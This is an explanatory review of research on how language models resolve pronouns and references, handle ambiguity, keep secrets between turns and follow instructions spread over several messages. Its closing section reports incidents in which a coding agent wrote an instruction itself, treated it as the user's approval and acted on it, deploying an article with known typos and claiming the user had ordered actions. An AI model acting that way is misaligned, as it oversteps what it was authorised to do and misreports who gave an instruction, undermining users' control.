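Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compares six open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with versions trained to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek made these versions by *distillation* (fine-tuning a model on text that a stronger model wrote) from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used about 600,000 examples of reasoning in maths, code and logic, and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

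Gautam used six sets of questions:

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Say whom the pronoun refers to | Wikipedia passages | 2,000 |
| KnowRef-60K | Say whom the pronoun refers to | Real sentences, partly altered | 3,060 |
| WinoPron | Say whom the pronoun refers to | Sentences by researchers, two people | 1,440 |
| MISGENDERED | Supply the pronoun | Sentences by researchers, one person | 3,300 |
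| RUFF, no distractor | Supply the pronoun | Sentences by researchers, one person | 2,160 |
| RUFF, one distractor | Supply the pronoun | Sentences by researchers, two people | 2,160 |

Each question came in five wordings, and the 12 models gave 847,200 answers in total. The original models answered directly, and the distilled models wrote a reasoning trace first.

Taking all the models together, distillation raised accuracy on every dataset, by 31% on average. This gain is relative, so it would take a model from 40% to about 52%. Accuracy on pronoun fidelity was still about 20 points lower than on coreference. When a text offered two candidates, most of the models did only slightly better than chance.

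The gains varied widely across models. Llama 3.1 8B had a relative improvement of 68%. Llama 3.3 70B gained much less on coreference, and distillation made it worse at pronoun fidelity on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without distractors.

### Did reasoning cause the gain?

Llama 3.3 70B also differed from the other five originals because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions. The others were base models, which have only learned to continue text. A base model given the instruction "Fill in the blank with the correct pronoun" may continue with something other than an answer. Distillation taught the base models to answer questions as well as to reason, so learning to follow instructions could explain much of their improvement.

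A manual check of 720 answers partly supports this. Before distillation, the models often left the question unanswered or hedged with phrases such as "her or his", and afterwards they almost never did either. But they also chose the wrong person or pronoun less often, which learning to give a definite answer wouldn't explain alone.

Gautam then looked at versions of the four Qwen models that had learned to follow instructions without DeepSeek's distillation. On coreference, distillation helped much more than this ordinary training did, so it must have taught the models more than how to follow instructions. Gautam suggests that the code in DeepSeek's examples may have contributed, since code training seems to help models with the box task. On pronoun fidelity, however, the instruction-tuned models beat the distilled ones, although they wrote far less. Gautam tentatively suggests that the distilled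 models write more than such a simple task needs.

Even on coreference, the study can't separate the effect of writing a trace from the effect of the training, since the distilled models always wrote one and the originals never did. Because of the earlier result with FLAN-T5-XXL, Gautam didn't ask the originals to reason. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in the same distilled model, as Mouseli and Moayedi did in the file-lock experiments.

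Distillation corrected 116 of the hand-checked answers, and Gautam judged the reasoning plausible in 78% of those cases. In one trace, the model must choose a pronoun form for Elijah, whose pronouns are "ae/aer/aer". It writes that "he" becomes "him" and "they" becomes "them" after a verb, then correctly chooses "aer".

In another, Keith's pronouns are "co/co/cos". The model interprets "co" as a couple of people, writes that Keith could do with some close friends, and answers "co". The answer is correct only because "co" happens to be the right form. In some other traces, the model relies on gender stereotypes or treats a pronoun as referring to the subject of the sentence.

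A model can answer correctly after nonsensical reasoning, and even a sensible trace may not have influenced the answer. Gautam did not alter the traces to test whether the answers depended on them.

Trained reasoning doesn't always outperform prompted reasoning. When models had to identify objects in shop dialogues, prompted reasoning added about 10 points on average, while R1, a model trained to reason, did poorly, according to *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026).

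### When a pronoun could refer to either person

In one trace that Gautam reproduces, William wondered who Kenneth was "when he saw the Man City shirt thing". The model replaced "he" with "William", found that the sentence made sense, and answered "William". It never tried "Kenneth", which also makes sense.

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice this kind of ambiguity, using 962 sentences with a strongly preferred reading and 968 without one. In "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", "he" most naturally refers to Matthew. In "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter", "she" could refer to Ruth or the aunt.

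When the models only had to name the person in the clear sentences, asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. It raised GPT-4o from 87.7% to 90.0% and lowered Llama 3.1 70B from 90.3% to 86.4%. GPT-4o's answers averaged 135 words when it was asked to reason step by step, compared with 14 for the plain question.

The researchers then allowed the models to answer "ambiguous":

| Model and prompt | Clear sentences: chose the right person | Ambiguous sentences: noticed the ambiguity |
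|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, may answer "ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, the same with step-by-step reasoning | 17.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, may answer "ambiguous" | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, the same with step-by-step reasoning | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| o3, may answer "ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning made both models much more likely to answer "ambiguous", even when the sentence was clear. The sum of the two figures in each row shows whether they also got better at telling ambiguous sentences from clear ones, because a model that answered "ambiguous" equally often for both kinds could not total more than 100. With reasoning, Llama's total rose from 92 to 118, so it did get better at telling them apart. GPT-4o's total fell from 125 to 110.

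OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on both measures under each of the two prompts the researchers tried with o3. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it provides no evidence that trained reasoning solves the problem.

People did much better, scoring 76.8% on the clear sentences and 78.5% on the ambiguous ones, but they answered on a five-point scale that included "probably". Shore and colleagues counted "probably Matthew" as correct if the sentence was clear and as noticing the ambiguity if it wasn't. The models in the table had no "probably" option when they chose between a name and "ambiguous". Some of the models' "errors" are also debatable, since even the clear sentences allow a second reading. For example, Matthew could have been telling Joshua about something Joshua had done.

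In a real conversation, a chatbot could ask the user who "she" refers to. *It Depends* (2025) reports that models seldom do this. They tend to pick one reading or cover all of them, especially when the user has asked for simple language.

### Turkish reflexives

Turkish has two words for "himself" or "herself", *kendi* and *kendisi*, and neither shows gender. In a sentence that translates word for word as "Ali saw that Fatma watched self", Fatma may have been watching herself or Ali. Turkish speakers accept both readings, with at most a mild preference for Fatma, the nearer name.

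Karakaş (2026), in *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?*, tested two models on 100 such sentences, half with each word. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini chose the nearer person 48 times. Trendyol-LLM-7B, a non-reasoning model adapted to Turkish, did so 71 times. The difference is too large to be chance, but neither score measures accuracy, because both readings are acceptable. o1-mini's nearly even split could mean that it recognises both readings or that it is guessing.

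The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning because the two models also differ in size, training and proficiency in Turkish, and Karakaş measured them in different ways. Karakaş had o1-mini choose between two continuations, but calculated which continuation was more predictable for Trendyol. The continuations are also a problem. In the published example they are "Ali watched" and "Fatma watched", and Fatma does the watching on either reading. A model could therefore prefer "Fatma watched" without resolving whom "self" refers to.

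### Newer models

The most recent commercial models in these studies of pronouns are GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, all more than a year old. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) updated the MISGENDERED questions and gave them to five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet. The models in the original 2023 study had scored 75.9% with "he" and "she", 31.0% with "they" and 7.6% with neopronouns. The newer models did markedly better, particularly with "he", "she" and "they", but were still inconsistent with neopronouns. The questions each mention only one person, so they don't test what happens when a second person's pronoun comes in between.

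The closest thing to a clean test of trained reasoning uses nested clauses instead of pronouns. In "The dog the cat chased ran away", a model that relies on what usually happens may misread the dog as the chaser. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares Claude with thinking on and off. At the fourth of six levels of complexity, thinking raised accuracy on hard questions from 24% to 68% for plausible sentences and from 24% to 72% for implausible ones. On the simplest sentences, where Claude already did well, thinking lowered its score on one group of questions from 95.0% to 82.5%. On very complex sentences, the models answered only about 60% of the hard questions correctly, even with thinking.

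## Shop dialogues: working out which object a customer means

In the pronoun tests, a model mostly had to choose between two people. A shop assistant may have to choose from dozens of objects, and the customer may mean several of them or none. The SIMMC 2.1 dataset poses this problem in about 11,000 dialogues between customers and an assistant in clothing and furniture shops. The average scene contains 19.7 objects, and some clothing scenes contain more than 55.

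*SIMMC 2.0* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the dataset, lists three ways to identify an object. "Please add it to cart" depends on the earlier dialogue, "that red shirt" depends on the scene, and "the one next to the one you mentioned" depends on both.

The dataset includes pictures, but a model can do the task from text alone. In *Exploring Multi-Modal Representations for Ambiguity Detection & Coreference Resolution*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2022) found that well-designed object representations can make a vision component unnecessary. Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle also use only text in *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems*. Their model receives a numbered list of objects with their type, colour, brand, price and rough location, followed by the dialogue. It must output the numbers of the objects that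 the customer's last message refers to, or an empty list if the message refers to none.

### Five steps to the brown table

In one dialogue, the assistant recommends a black chair (object 7). The customer then asks who makes "the table" and how customers rate it. The assistant asks which table, and the customer answers, "The brown table. The one right next to the black chair."

Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle prescribe five reasoning steps and include this dialogue in the prompt as a solved example:

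1. **Find the referring expressions.** The customer's whole reply describes one object.
2. **List the properties they mention.** The object is a brown table next to a black chair.
3. **Match the properties to the list.** Only object 6 is a brown table.
4. **Resolve any ambiguity from the earlier dialogue.** There is none.
5. **Give the object numbers, or nothing if unsure.** The answer is 6.

The colour alone is enough to identify the object here. In the list, object 6 is on the "left" and the black chair is in the "center", so a model can't confirm that they are next to each other. If the shop had two brown tables on the left, the list wouldn't show which one the customer meant.

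### Fewer objects named

The researchers tested seven open models on 8,609 customer messages. The zero-shot prompt contained only the instructions, the object list and the dialogue. The few-shot prompt added three solved examples. The reasoning prompt also included the five steps and the written reasoning for each example.

They scored the answers by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the objects the model named that were right, and recall is the share of the right objects that it named. Suppose a customer means two rugs. A model that names four objects, including both rugs, has 50% precision and 100% recall. A model that names only one of the rugs has 100% precision and 50% recall. F1 combines the two measures:

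F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both models get an F1 of 67%, although one named too many objects and the other too few.

| Model | F1: zero-shot, few-shot, with reasoning | Precision: few-shot, with reasoning | Recall: few-shot, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 39.9, 47.1, 51.6 | 39.1, 60.0 | 59.2, 45.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 25.6, 26.6, 40.4 | 19.6, 37.9 | 41.4, 43.2 |
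| Mistral 7B | 37.1, 39.8, 45.5 | 29.1, 39.8 | 62.7, 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.1, 40.9, 53.4 | 28.8, 49.9 | 70.1, 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5, 42.0, 55.5 | 30.3, 52.2 | 68.4, 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 8B | 34.2, 36.8, 48.2 | 25.3, 53.5 | 67.2, 43.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.0, 51.1, 60.0 | 39.3, 58.7 | 73.1, 61.4 |

Reasoning raised F1 by 10 points on average compared with the few-shot prompt. Precision rose by about 20 points (the researchers say 19), and recall fell by about 11.

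Reasoning mainly stopped Qwen2.5 7B from naming too many objects. Precision rose by 21.06 points and F1 by 12.49, while recall fell by 12.73. For every 100 objects that customers meant, the model named about 243 without reasoning, of which 70 were right and 173 wrong. With reasoning, it named about 115, of which 57 were right and 58 wrong.

Some of this may be due to the prompts. The published prompts without reasoning prefill the response with the opening of the list of object numbers, which leaves the model no room to reason first and may push it to name something. All the prompts include an instruction to name nothing if unsure, but the five steps repeat it. Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle didn't test the repeated instruction without the reasoning.

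Another of their experiments suggests that reasoning does more than make models cautious. Without reasoning, the models made little use of the object descriptions. Removing them from the few-shot prompt raised Qwen2.5's F1 from 40.9 to 42.9 and lowered Llama 3.3's only from 51.1 to 50.5. The models relied more on the object numbers that the prompt attaches to earlier mentions in the dialogue. Removing those numbers lowered Qwen2.5's F1 by more than ten points and Llama 3.3's by nearly five.

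Removing the descriptions also stopped Llama 3.3 from naming too many objects. Its precision rose to 56.9%, close to the 58.7% it reached with reasoning. But its recall was only 45.4%, against 61.4% with reasoning. Without descriptions, a model is unlikely to find a table that nobody has mentioned. Writing out the table's properties probably helps the model find it in the list, although the researchers didn't test reasoning without the descriptions.

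### Training for the task

Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 had greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B's handling of pronouns, but on shop dialogues the distilled model did worse than Llama 3.1 8B with every prompt. With reasoning, its precision was slightly higher than Llama's, but it found only 44% of the objects customers meant, compared with 59% for Llama.

This is weak evidence against trained reasoning. The distilled model did gain 11.5 points of F1 from the researchers' five steps, but it had to follow those steps instead of reasoning the way it had learned. The researchers didn't report a test in which it could reason freely.

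Supervised training on shop dialogues worked well only when the model was tested on the same kind of shop. A system based on BART, an older language model, scored an F1 of 70.9 on clothing after training on clothing, but 6.4 on furniture, barely better than the 5.1 that random guessing scores on the whole dataset. After training on furniture, it scored 78.8 on furniture and 5.4 on clothing. Qwen2.5, without extra training, scored 63.2 on furniture when it reasoned and was given solved examples only from clothing.

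Fine-tuning a large language model gave the best results. After training on clothing, Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.6 on clothing and 75.5 on furniture without writing any reasoning. Prompting it to reason lowered these scores to 66.1 and 65.0. Across both fine-tuned models and both kinds of shop, reasoning lowered the score in seven of eight comparisons. The models had been trained to output object numbers directly, without writing steps first. Still, a shop with enough labelled dialogues could get better answers from fine-tuning than from prompted reasoning, without paying for the extra tokens.

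### When the assistant should ask

The customer mentioned that the table was brown only because the assistant had asked which table they meant. At that point, asking was better than guessing or following the prompts' instruction to name nothing.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) turns SIMMC 2.1 into a test of this decision. The model sees a list of the objects the customer could mean, without their colours or other visual properties. It can ask up to three questions, such as what brand the object is, and a program answers for the customer. A right final answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. If two objects are equally likely, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that shows which one the customer means earns 0.9. In general, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five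 percentage points.

They tested Qwen2.5 7B on 2,483 customer messages, 782 of them ambiguous:

| Approach | Asked when the reference was clear | Didn't ask when it was ambiguous | Right object | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 51.9% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 0.486 |
| Never ask | 0% | 100% | 79.2% | 0.584 |
| Reason step by step, then ask or answer | 78.6% | 16.5% | 85.5% | 0.518 |
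| Always ask once | 100% | 0% | 89.2% | 0.684 |
| Trained on ideal decisions | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.938 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the model asked about most of the ambiguous references, but it asked almost as often about clear ones. The two should have been easy to tell apart, because a clear reference came with a list of just one object. Because of the extra questions, the model earned less than if it had never asked. Shore and colleagues found a similar tendency with pronouns.

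The default row isn't a clean baseline, because its prompt didn't mention identifying an object or asking questions. Many of the replies counted as questions were offers to add something to the cart. In a smaller set of dialogues, 368 first replies counted as questions, but only 6 of them asked which object the customer meant.

Training improved the model's decisions about when to ask a question much more reliably than reasoning did, and 150 training dialogues were enough for it to get nearly all of those decisions right. More data mainly helped it choose good questions and decide when to stop asking. However, the simulated customer always gave exact answers, which real customers don't.

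Khebour and Krishnaswamy also trained a small add-on to choose between a question and an answer that the model had already drafted. Its prompt included a line listing the objects that were still possible, much like a note. This line sped up training, but removing it afterwards changed none of the add-on's 690 decisions in a test, because the add-on was getting the same information from a set of numbers.

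A model can also notice an ambiguity while reasoning and then ignore it in its answer. In *RACQUET*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) asked people and models questions such as "What color is the bus?" about pictures with several buses. People asked which one or described more than one in 91% of their responses. GPT-4o did best among the models, at 43.3%. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, 69% of its responses mentioned several possible referents somewhere. But none of the three models tested this way acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers.

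*It Depends* reports a similar failure in text. In one of its conversations, the assistant has mentioned a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o handled 81.1% of such questions acceptably, by asking what "it" meant, covering both flying things or hedging. With a prompt to reason first, the share fell to 44.5%. The model asked for clarification more often, but about half the time it explained why only one of the two could fly. The reasoning prompt included an instruction either to ask or to answer, which discouraged hedging, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

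Fine-tuning helped here too, raising Llama 3.1 8B's share of acceptable replies from 13.5% to 96.5%. But the model became more likely to ask for clarification or hedge when only one object made sense.

In programming, a request to output "the square of A + B" could mean squaring the sum or squaring only A. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 419 programming tasks with necessary details removed. Reasoning improved the code but barely helped the models spot what was missing.

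Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, are more positive about reasoning. They studied dialogues from the game Minecraft, in which one player tells another what to build. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions without step-by-step reasoning, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when also shown an example. On 16 ambiguous references to places or blocks, it asked 0, 1 and 3 relevant questions respectively. These numbers are tiny, and the example showed a builder asking which block the speaker meant, so the model may have copied that behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B asked five relevant questions, more than any other model. Madge and colleagues group it with reasoning models, but Meta didn't train it to write a reasoning trace.

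The human builders asked no questions about those 16 references. In one dialogue, the speaker asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed the wrong block, fixed the mistake and asked, "like that?" A misplaced block takes moments to move, so guessing and checking can be quicker than asking first.

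## The secret number and other long exchanges: what survives between turns

A clarifying question helps only if the model can still use what it worked out before the user's answer arrived. Mozer and colleagues reproduce a guessing game in which Gemini 3 Thinking fails to do this. The user asks it to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply only "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The user first guesses 60. The model picks 42 in its reasoning trace and correctly answers "lower". The user then guesses 42, and the model answers "lower" again.

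"The number" referred to one fixed number, and the model lost track of it. The system may have removed the trace before the second guess, leaving the model with only its visible reply that the number is below 60. "Lower" would then be a sensible answer, since any number from 1 to 41 makes both replies true. Only someone who had read the trace could tell that it was wrong. The other possibility is that the trace was still in the context and the model didn't use it.

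Mozer and colleagues, who all work at Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, say that the trace was part of the model's input. If they are right, writing the number down was not enough, because the second answer didn't depend on it. The published exchange shows no new trace before that answer, so the model may have replied without checking its number. A single exchange can't show how often this happens, and Mozer and colleagues add that developers may have trained other models to avoid this mistake.

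Lost reasoning can't explain every failure in this game. Gemini 3 Fast, which showed no reasoning, indicated that its number was below 60, below 41 and above 70. These replies contradict each other, even though all of them were in the visible conversation. As Mozer and colleagues point out, a model can play without choosing a number, as long as each reply fits the earlier ones.

### When earlier reasoning stays in the context

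Whether a model can read its old traces depends on the model and on the software around it. These are the current defaults for developers:

| Company | Keeps reasoning from all earlier turns | Keeps only the current turn's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Older Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 |
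| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Earlier models |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a secret number that appears only in the reasoning trace is gone by the next guess. With Claude Fable 5.2, it stays if the developer's software sends the trace back with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic recommends sending it back but requires this only while the model is using tools, so a chat application may send back only the visible text and lose the number.

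Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists other ways a model's earlier reasoning can be lost. Some models can't read other models' reasoning traces. If an application switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of a game, Opus 5.5 has to continue without the earlier reasoning. The same happens when one model refuses a request and a fallback model takes over. Editing an earlier message can also make later traces unusable. The player may not see that any of this has happened.

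The reasoning is useful for more than secrets. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests on puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. The benchmark's standard software deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, as ChatGPT does. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

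According to Anthropic's documentation, keeping old reasoning does not reduce performance. That may be true on average for its models, but outdated notes did mislead Qwen3-8B in the file-lock experiments. A secret number is an easier case because it never changes.

### Hangman and private memory

In hangman, one player chooses a secret word and the other guesses letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can't reliably host the game if it can read only the visible conversation.

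Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses G. If the secret word is "game", the model must fill in the G. If the word is "lake", it must say that there is no G. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases. Baldelli and colleagues write the model's reply as

y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t)

where H_{t−1} is the visible conversation so far, x_t is the player's new message, and π gives the probability of each possible reply. The secret word doesn't appear in the formula, so the probabilities are the same whether the word is "game" or "lake". The model can't be sure of giving the right reply in both cases unless the conversation itself reveals the word.

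The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that always chose "game" would need no memory. A model that hasn't chosen a word can still appear to have one by making each reply fit some word, and the player may never notice.

To catch bluffing, the researchers stop the game after four turns and make several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word. The five words they test all fit the board and include the one the model revealed. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the rest, and hasn't given the word away earlier. A second game works the same way, but the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

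They tested four open reasoning models with several kinds of memory. Four existing memory systems store information from the conversation and look it up later. Another design keeps all of the model's earlier reasoning. The researchers' own designs give the model a short note that the player can't see. In some versions the model decides when to update the note, and in others the software makes it do so every turn. They also varied how the model edits the note, and the table shows the version in which it rewrites the whole note. Each figure comes from 50 games.

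| Memory | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | Hangman: Qwen3 32B, 235B | Diagnosis: GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | Diagnosis: Qwen3 32B, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2%, 12% | 4%, 12% | 2%, 26% | 12%, 14% |
| Best of the four existing systems | 6%, 14% | 6%, 8% | 4%, 50% | 20%, 28% |
| All earlier reasoning | 94%, 82% | 94%, 98% | 66%, 54% | 16%, 82% |
| Private note, updated when the model decides | 50%, 72% | 12%, 78% | 46%, 50% | 14%, 26% |
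| Private note, updated every turn | 76%, 98% | 92%, 100% | 70%, 96% | 18%, 56% |

Keeping the reasoning between turns repaired most of the failures in hangman. This suggests that models usually fail at such games because their earlier reasoning is gone, not because they ignore it. Baldelli and colleagues also saw ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Claude (Sonnet 4.5) and Gemini (Gemini 3) fail at hangman. According to the companies' current documentation, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 drop old reasoning by default.

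But keeping the reasoning didn't always work. GPT-OSS 120B passed only 54% of diagnosis games with all its reasoning in the context, compared with 96% with a note it updated every turn. The note may have helped because it stated the illness briefly and prominently, while the full reasoning mixed it with many other thoughts. The note was also shorter, typically under 100 tokens, while the accumulated reasoning was roughly ten times as long.

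Qwen3 32B did badly at diagnosis with every kind of memory because it often told the player which illness it had. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that its safety training favours openness over keeping a secret. Without memory, GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another copy of the same conversation, and in hangman GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words.

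The four existing memory systems mostly failed because they store what the participants said, and nobody had said the secret. The exception was Mem0, which raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 50% at diagnosis, close to what that model achieved with all its reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues overlook this result when they conclude that such systems do no better than no memory.

### Finding the third of several similar replies

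Even when everything the model needs is in the visible conversation, the model may have trouble finding it. Suppose that during a very long chat, Maya asks a chatbot for five poems about trains and many other pieces of writing, then asks it to repeat the third train poem. Tests of *multi-round coreference resolution*, or MRCR, consist of requests like this. *TrajLong* (2026) describes the task as finding and reproducing one of the replies to a series of similar requests. According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several popular benchmarks are based on this task, including one from OpenAI.

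"The third poem about trains" has only one referent, but five poems match most of the description. The model has to put them in order, and without written reasoning it has to do so before writing the first word of its reply.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores for two models on a version of the test with up to a million tokens of text, with reasoning switched off and at two levels of effort:

| Model | No reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
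|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |

The scores measure how closely the model's text matches the requested item. Reasoning added almost 40 points to each model's score, while raising the effort from high to maximum added less than two. A trace could help by listing the matching poems in order, so the model can find the third and copy it. The scores don't show whether the traces did this, or whether changing a trace would have changed the reply. MRCR also involves no pronouns or changing facts, so a model that scores high may still fail to follow an ordinary conversation.

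### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In an MRCR test, the model gets a clear request at the end and can work backwards from it. Users often start with a vague request instead and supply the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

They took 600 complete instructions and split each into pieces. One is a maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come later, at most one per message. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. The other tasks included writing computer code, querying databases and summarising documents.

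A model that answers too early can fail to correct itself later. If the user has given the rate and the target but hasn't mentioned the melting, the model may answer "three hours". When the user mentions the melting, the right answer becomes five hours, but "three hours" and the working behind it are still in the conversation.

When the user split an instruction across several messages, the 15 models kept on average only 61% of their score from when the user gave the whole instruction at once. They kept 95% when the researchers listed the same pieces in one message, so the rewording had done little harm. The scores fell mainly because the models became less consistent. Repeated runs of the same conversation differed by about 50 points between good and bad attempts. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to make the models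 perform worse.

The two reasoning models declined about as much as the others. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%. On database queries, R1 fell from 92.1% to 31.5%. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies are part of the cause. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user asked for. However, the study didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences between the models could have hidden a benefit from reasoning.

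The researchers also tried restating what the user had said. In one version, the user repeated all the details in a final message. In another, each new message repeated all the details so far. These are the average scores on four tasks:

| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces in one list | One piece per message | Restated at the end | Restated every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
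| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A final restatement recovered about half of the loss, but a real system can't identify the last message in advance. Restating everything at every turn recovered less than a third of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and less than a fifth for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with a final restatement than with the list, although both gave it all the details in one message. The main difference was that the restatement came after a conversation that included the model's own earlier answers. Repeating a prompt lets the model reread the user's words but leaves its earlier mistakes in the conversation.

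Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute models' trouble with such conversations to misjudging what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. A training experiment supports the view that models have the ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, had each model teach itself, with the version that saw all the details in one message as the teacher and the version that saw them spread over several as the student. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues say that even the leading models still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces.

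### When a model's own replies mislead it

If old replies cause errors, deleting them might help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, including GPT-5.2, replied to shortened versions of the conversations, and GPT-5 compared these replies with those based on the full versions.

| What the model received | Compared with the full conversation |
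|---|---|
| All the user's messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | Often better |
| The previous exchange and the new message | Often as good |
| The user's messages without any replies | Slightly lower quality, but equally on topic |
| The new message alone | Much worse |

Shortening old replies to one sentence worked best. When the context held the full replies, the models sometimes rehashed them instead of addressing the new message. The old replies in this experiment came from the recorded conversations, not from the models being tested, despite what the study's title suggests. When the context held the models' own replies, deleting them often made little difference.

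These results arise partly because many of users' later messages, 36.4% by the researchers' count, made sense on their own. Others do need the earlier reply. In one conversation, the user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the chatbot's list of citations, "the second one" has no referent. A system that deletes old replies therefore has to recognise such messages. Huang and colleagues trained a simple program to decide when to delete old replies. It preserved over 99% of the performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

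They also looked for errors that spread from one reply to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, found them in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies, or 14.3%. Some were errors of reference. In one story, the user introduced a new location, and the model confused it with an earlier one. In another conversation, the user asked for code that used one method of analysing data and later for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the researchers removed its earlier reply.

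Deleting the model's replies recovered part of the accuracy lost on maths problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. Some of the original failures began with a detail the model had invented early on. In another failure, faulty reasoning persisted over several turns until the model concluded that the problem was impossible.

Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies in 96 of the flawed cases with unrelated text of the same length, to check whether the errors came from the content of those replies or just from the length of the conversation. The judge then found none of the errors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can hardly carry over faulty code from a reply that no longer contains it, and some errors might have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original conversation.

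In one of these tests, the researchers put replies that made no sense into GPT-5.2's turns. The model noticed that they made no sense, but took them for its own and apologised to the user for having written "unrelated garbage text".

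## Coding agents that take their own words for the user's

GPT-5.2 apologised for words it hadn't written because they appeared in its own turns. Coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands, have made the opposite mistake by writing an instruction, mistaking it for the user's and carrying it out.

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January 2026. In one, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five real typos. It then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

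In the other case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then replied to itself, "That's enough, thanks! Great that we got the captcha solved." The invented reply added that the user would look up the remaining routes by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) relays two more cases. A Reddit user reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given the order. In the other case, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history), then treated its own question as the user's approval.

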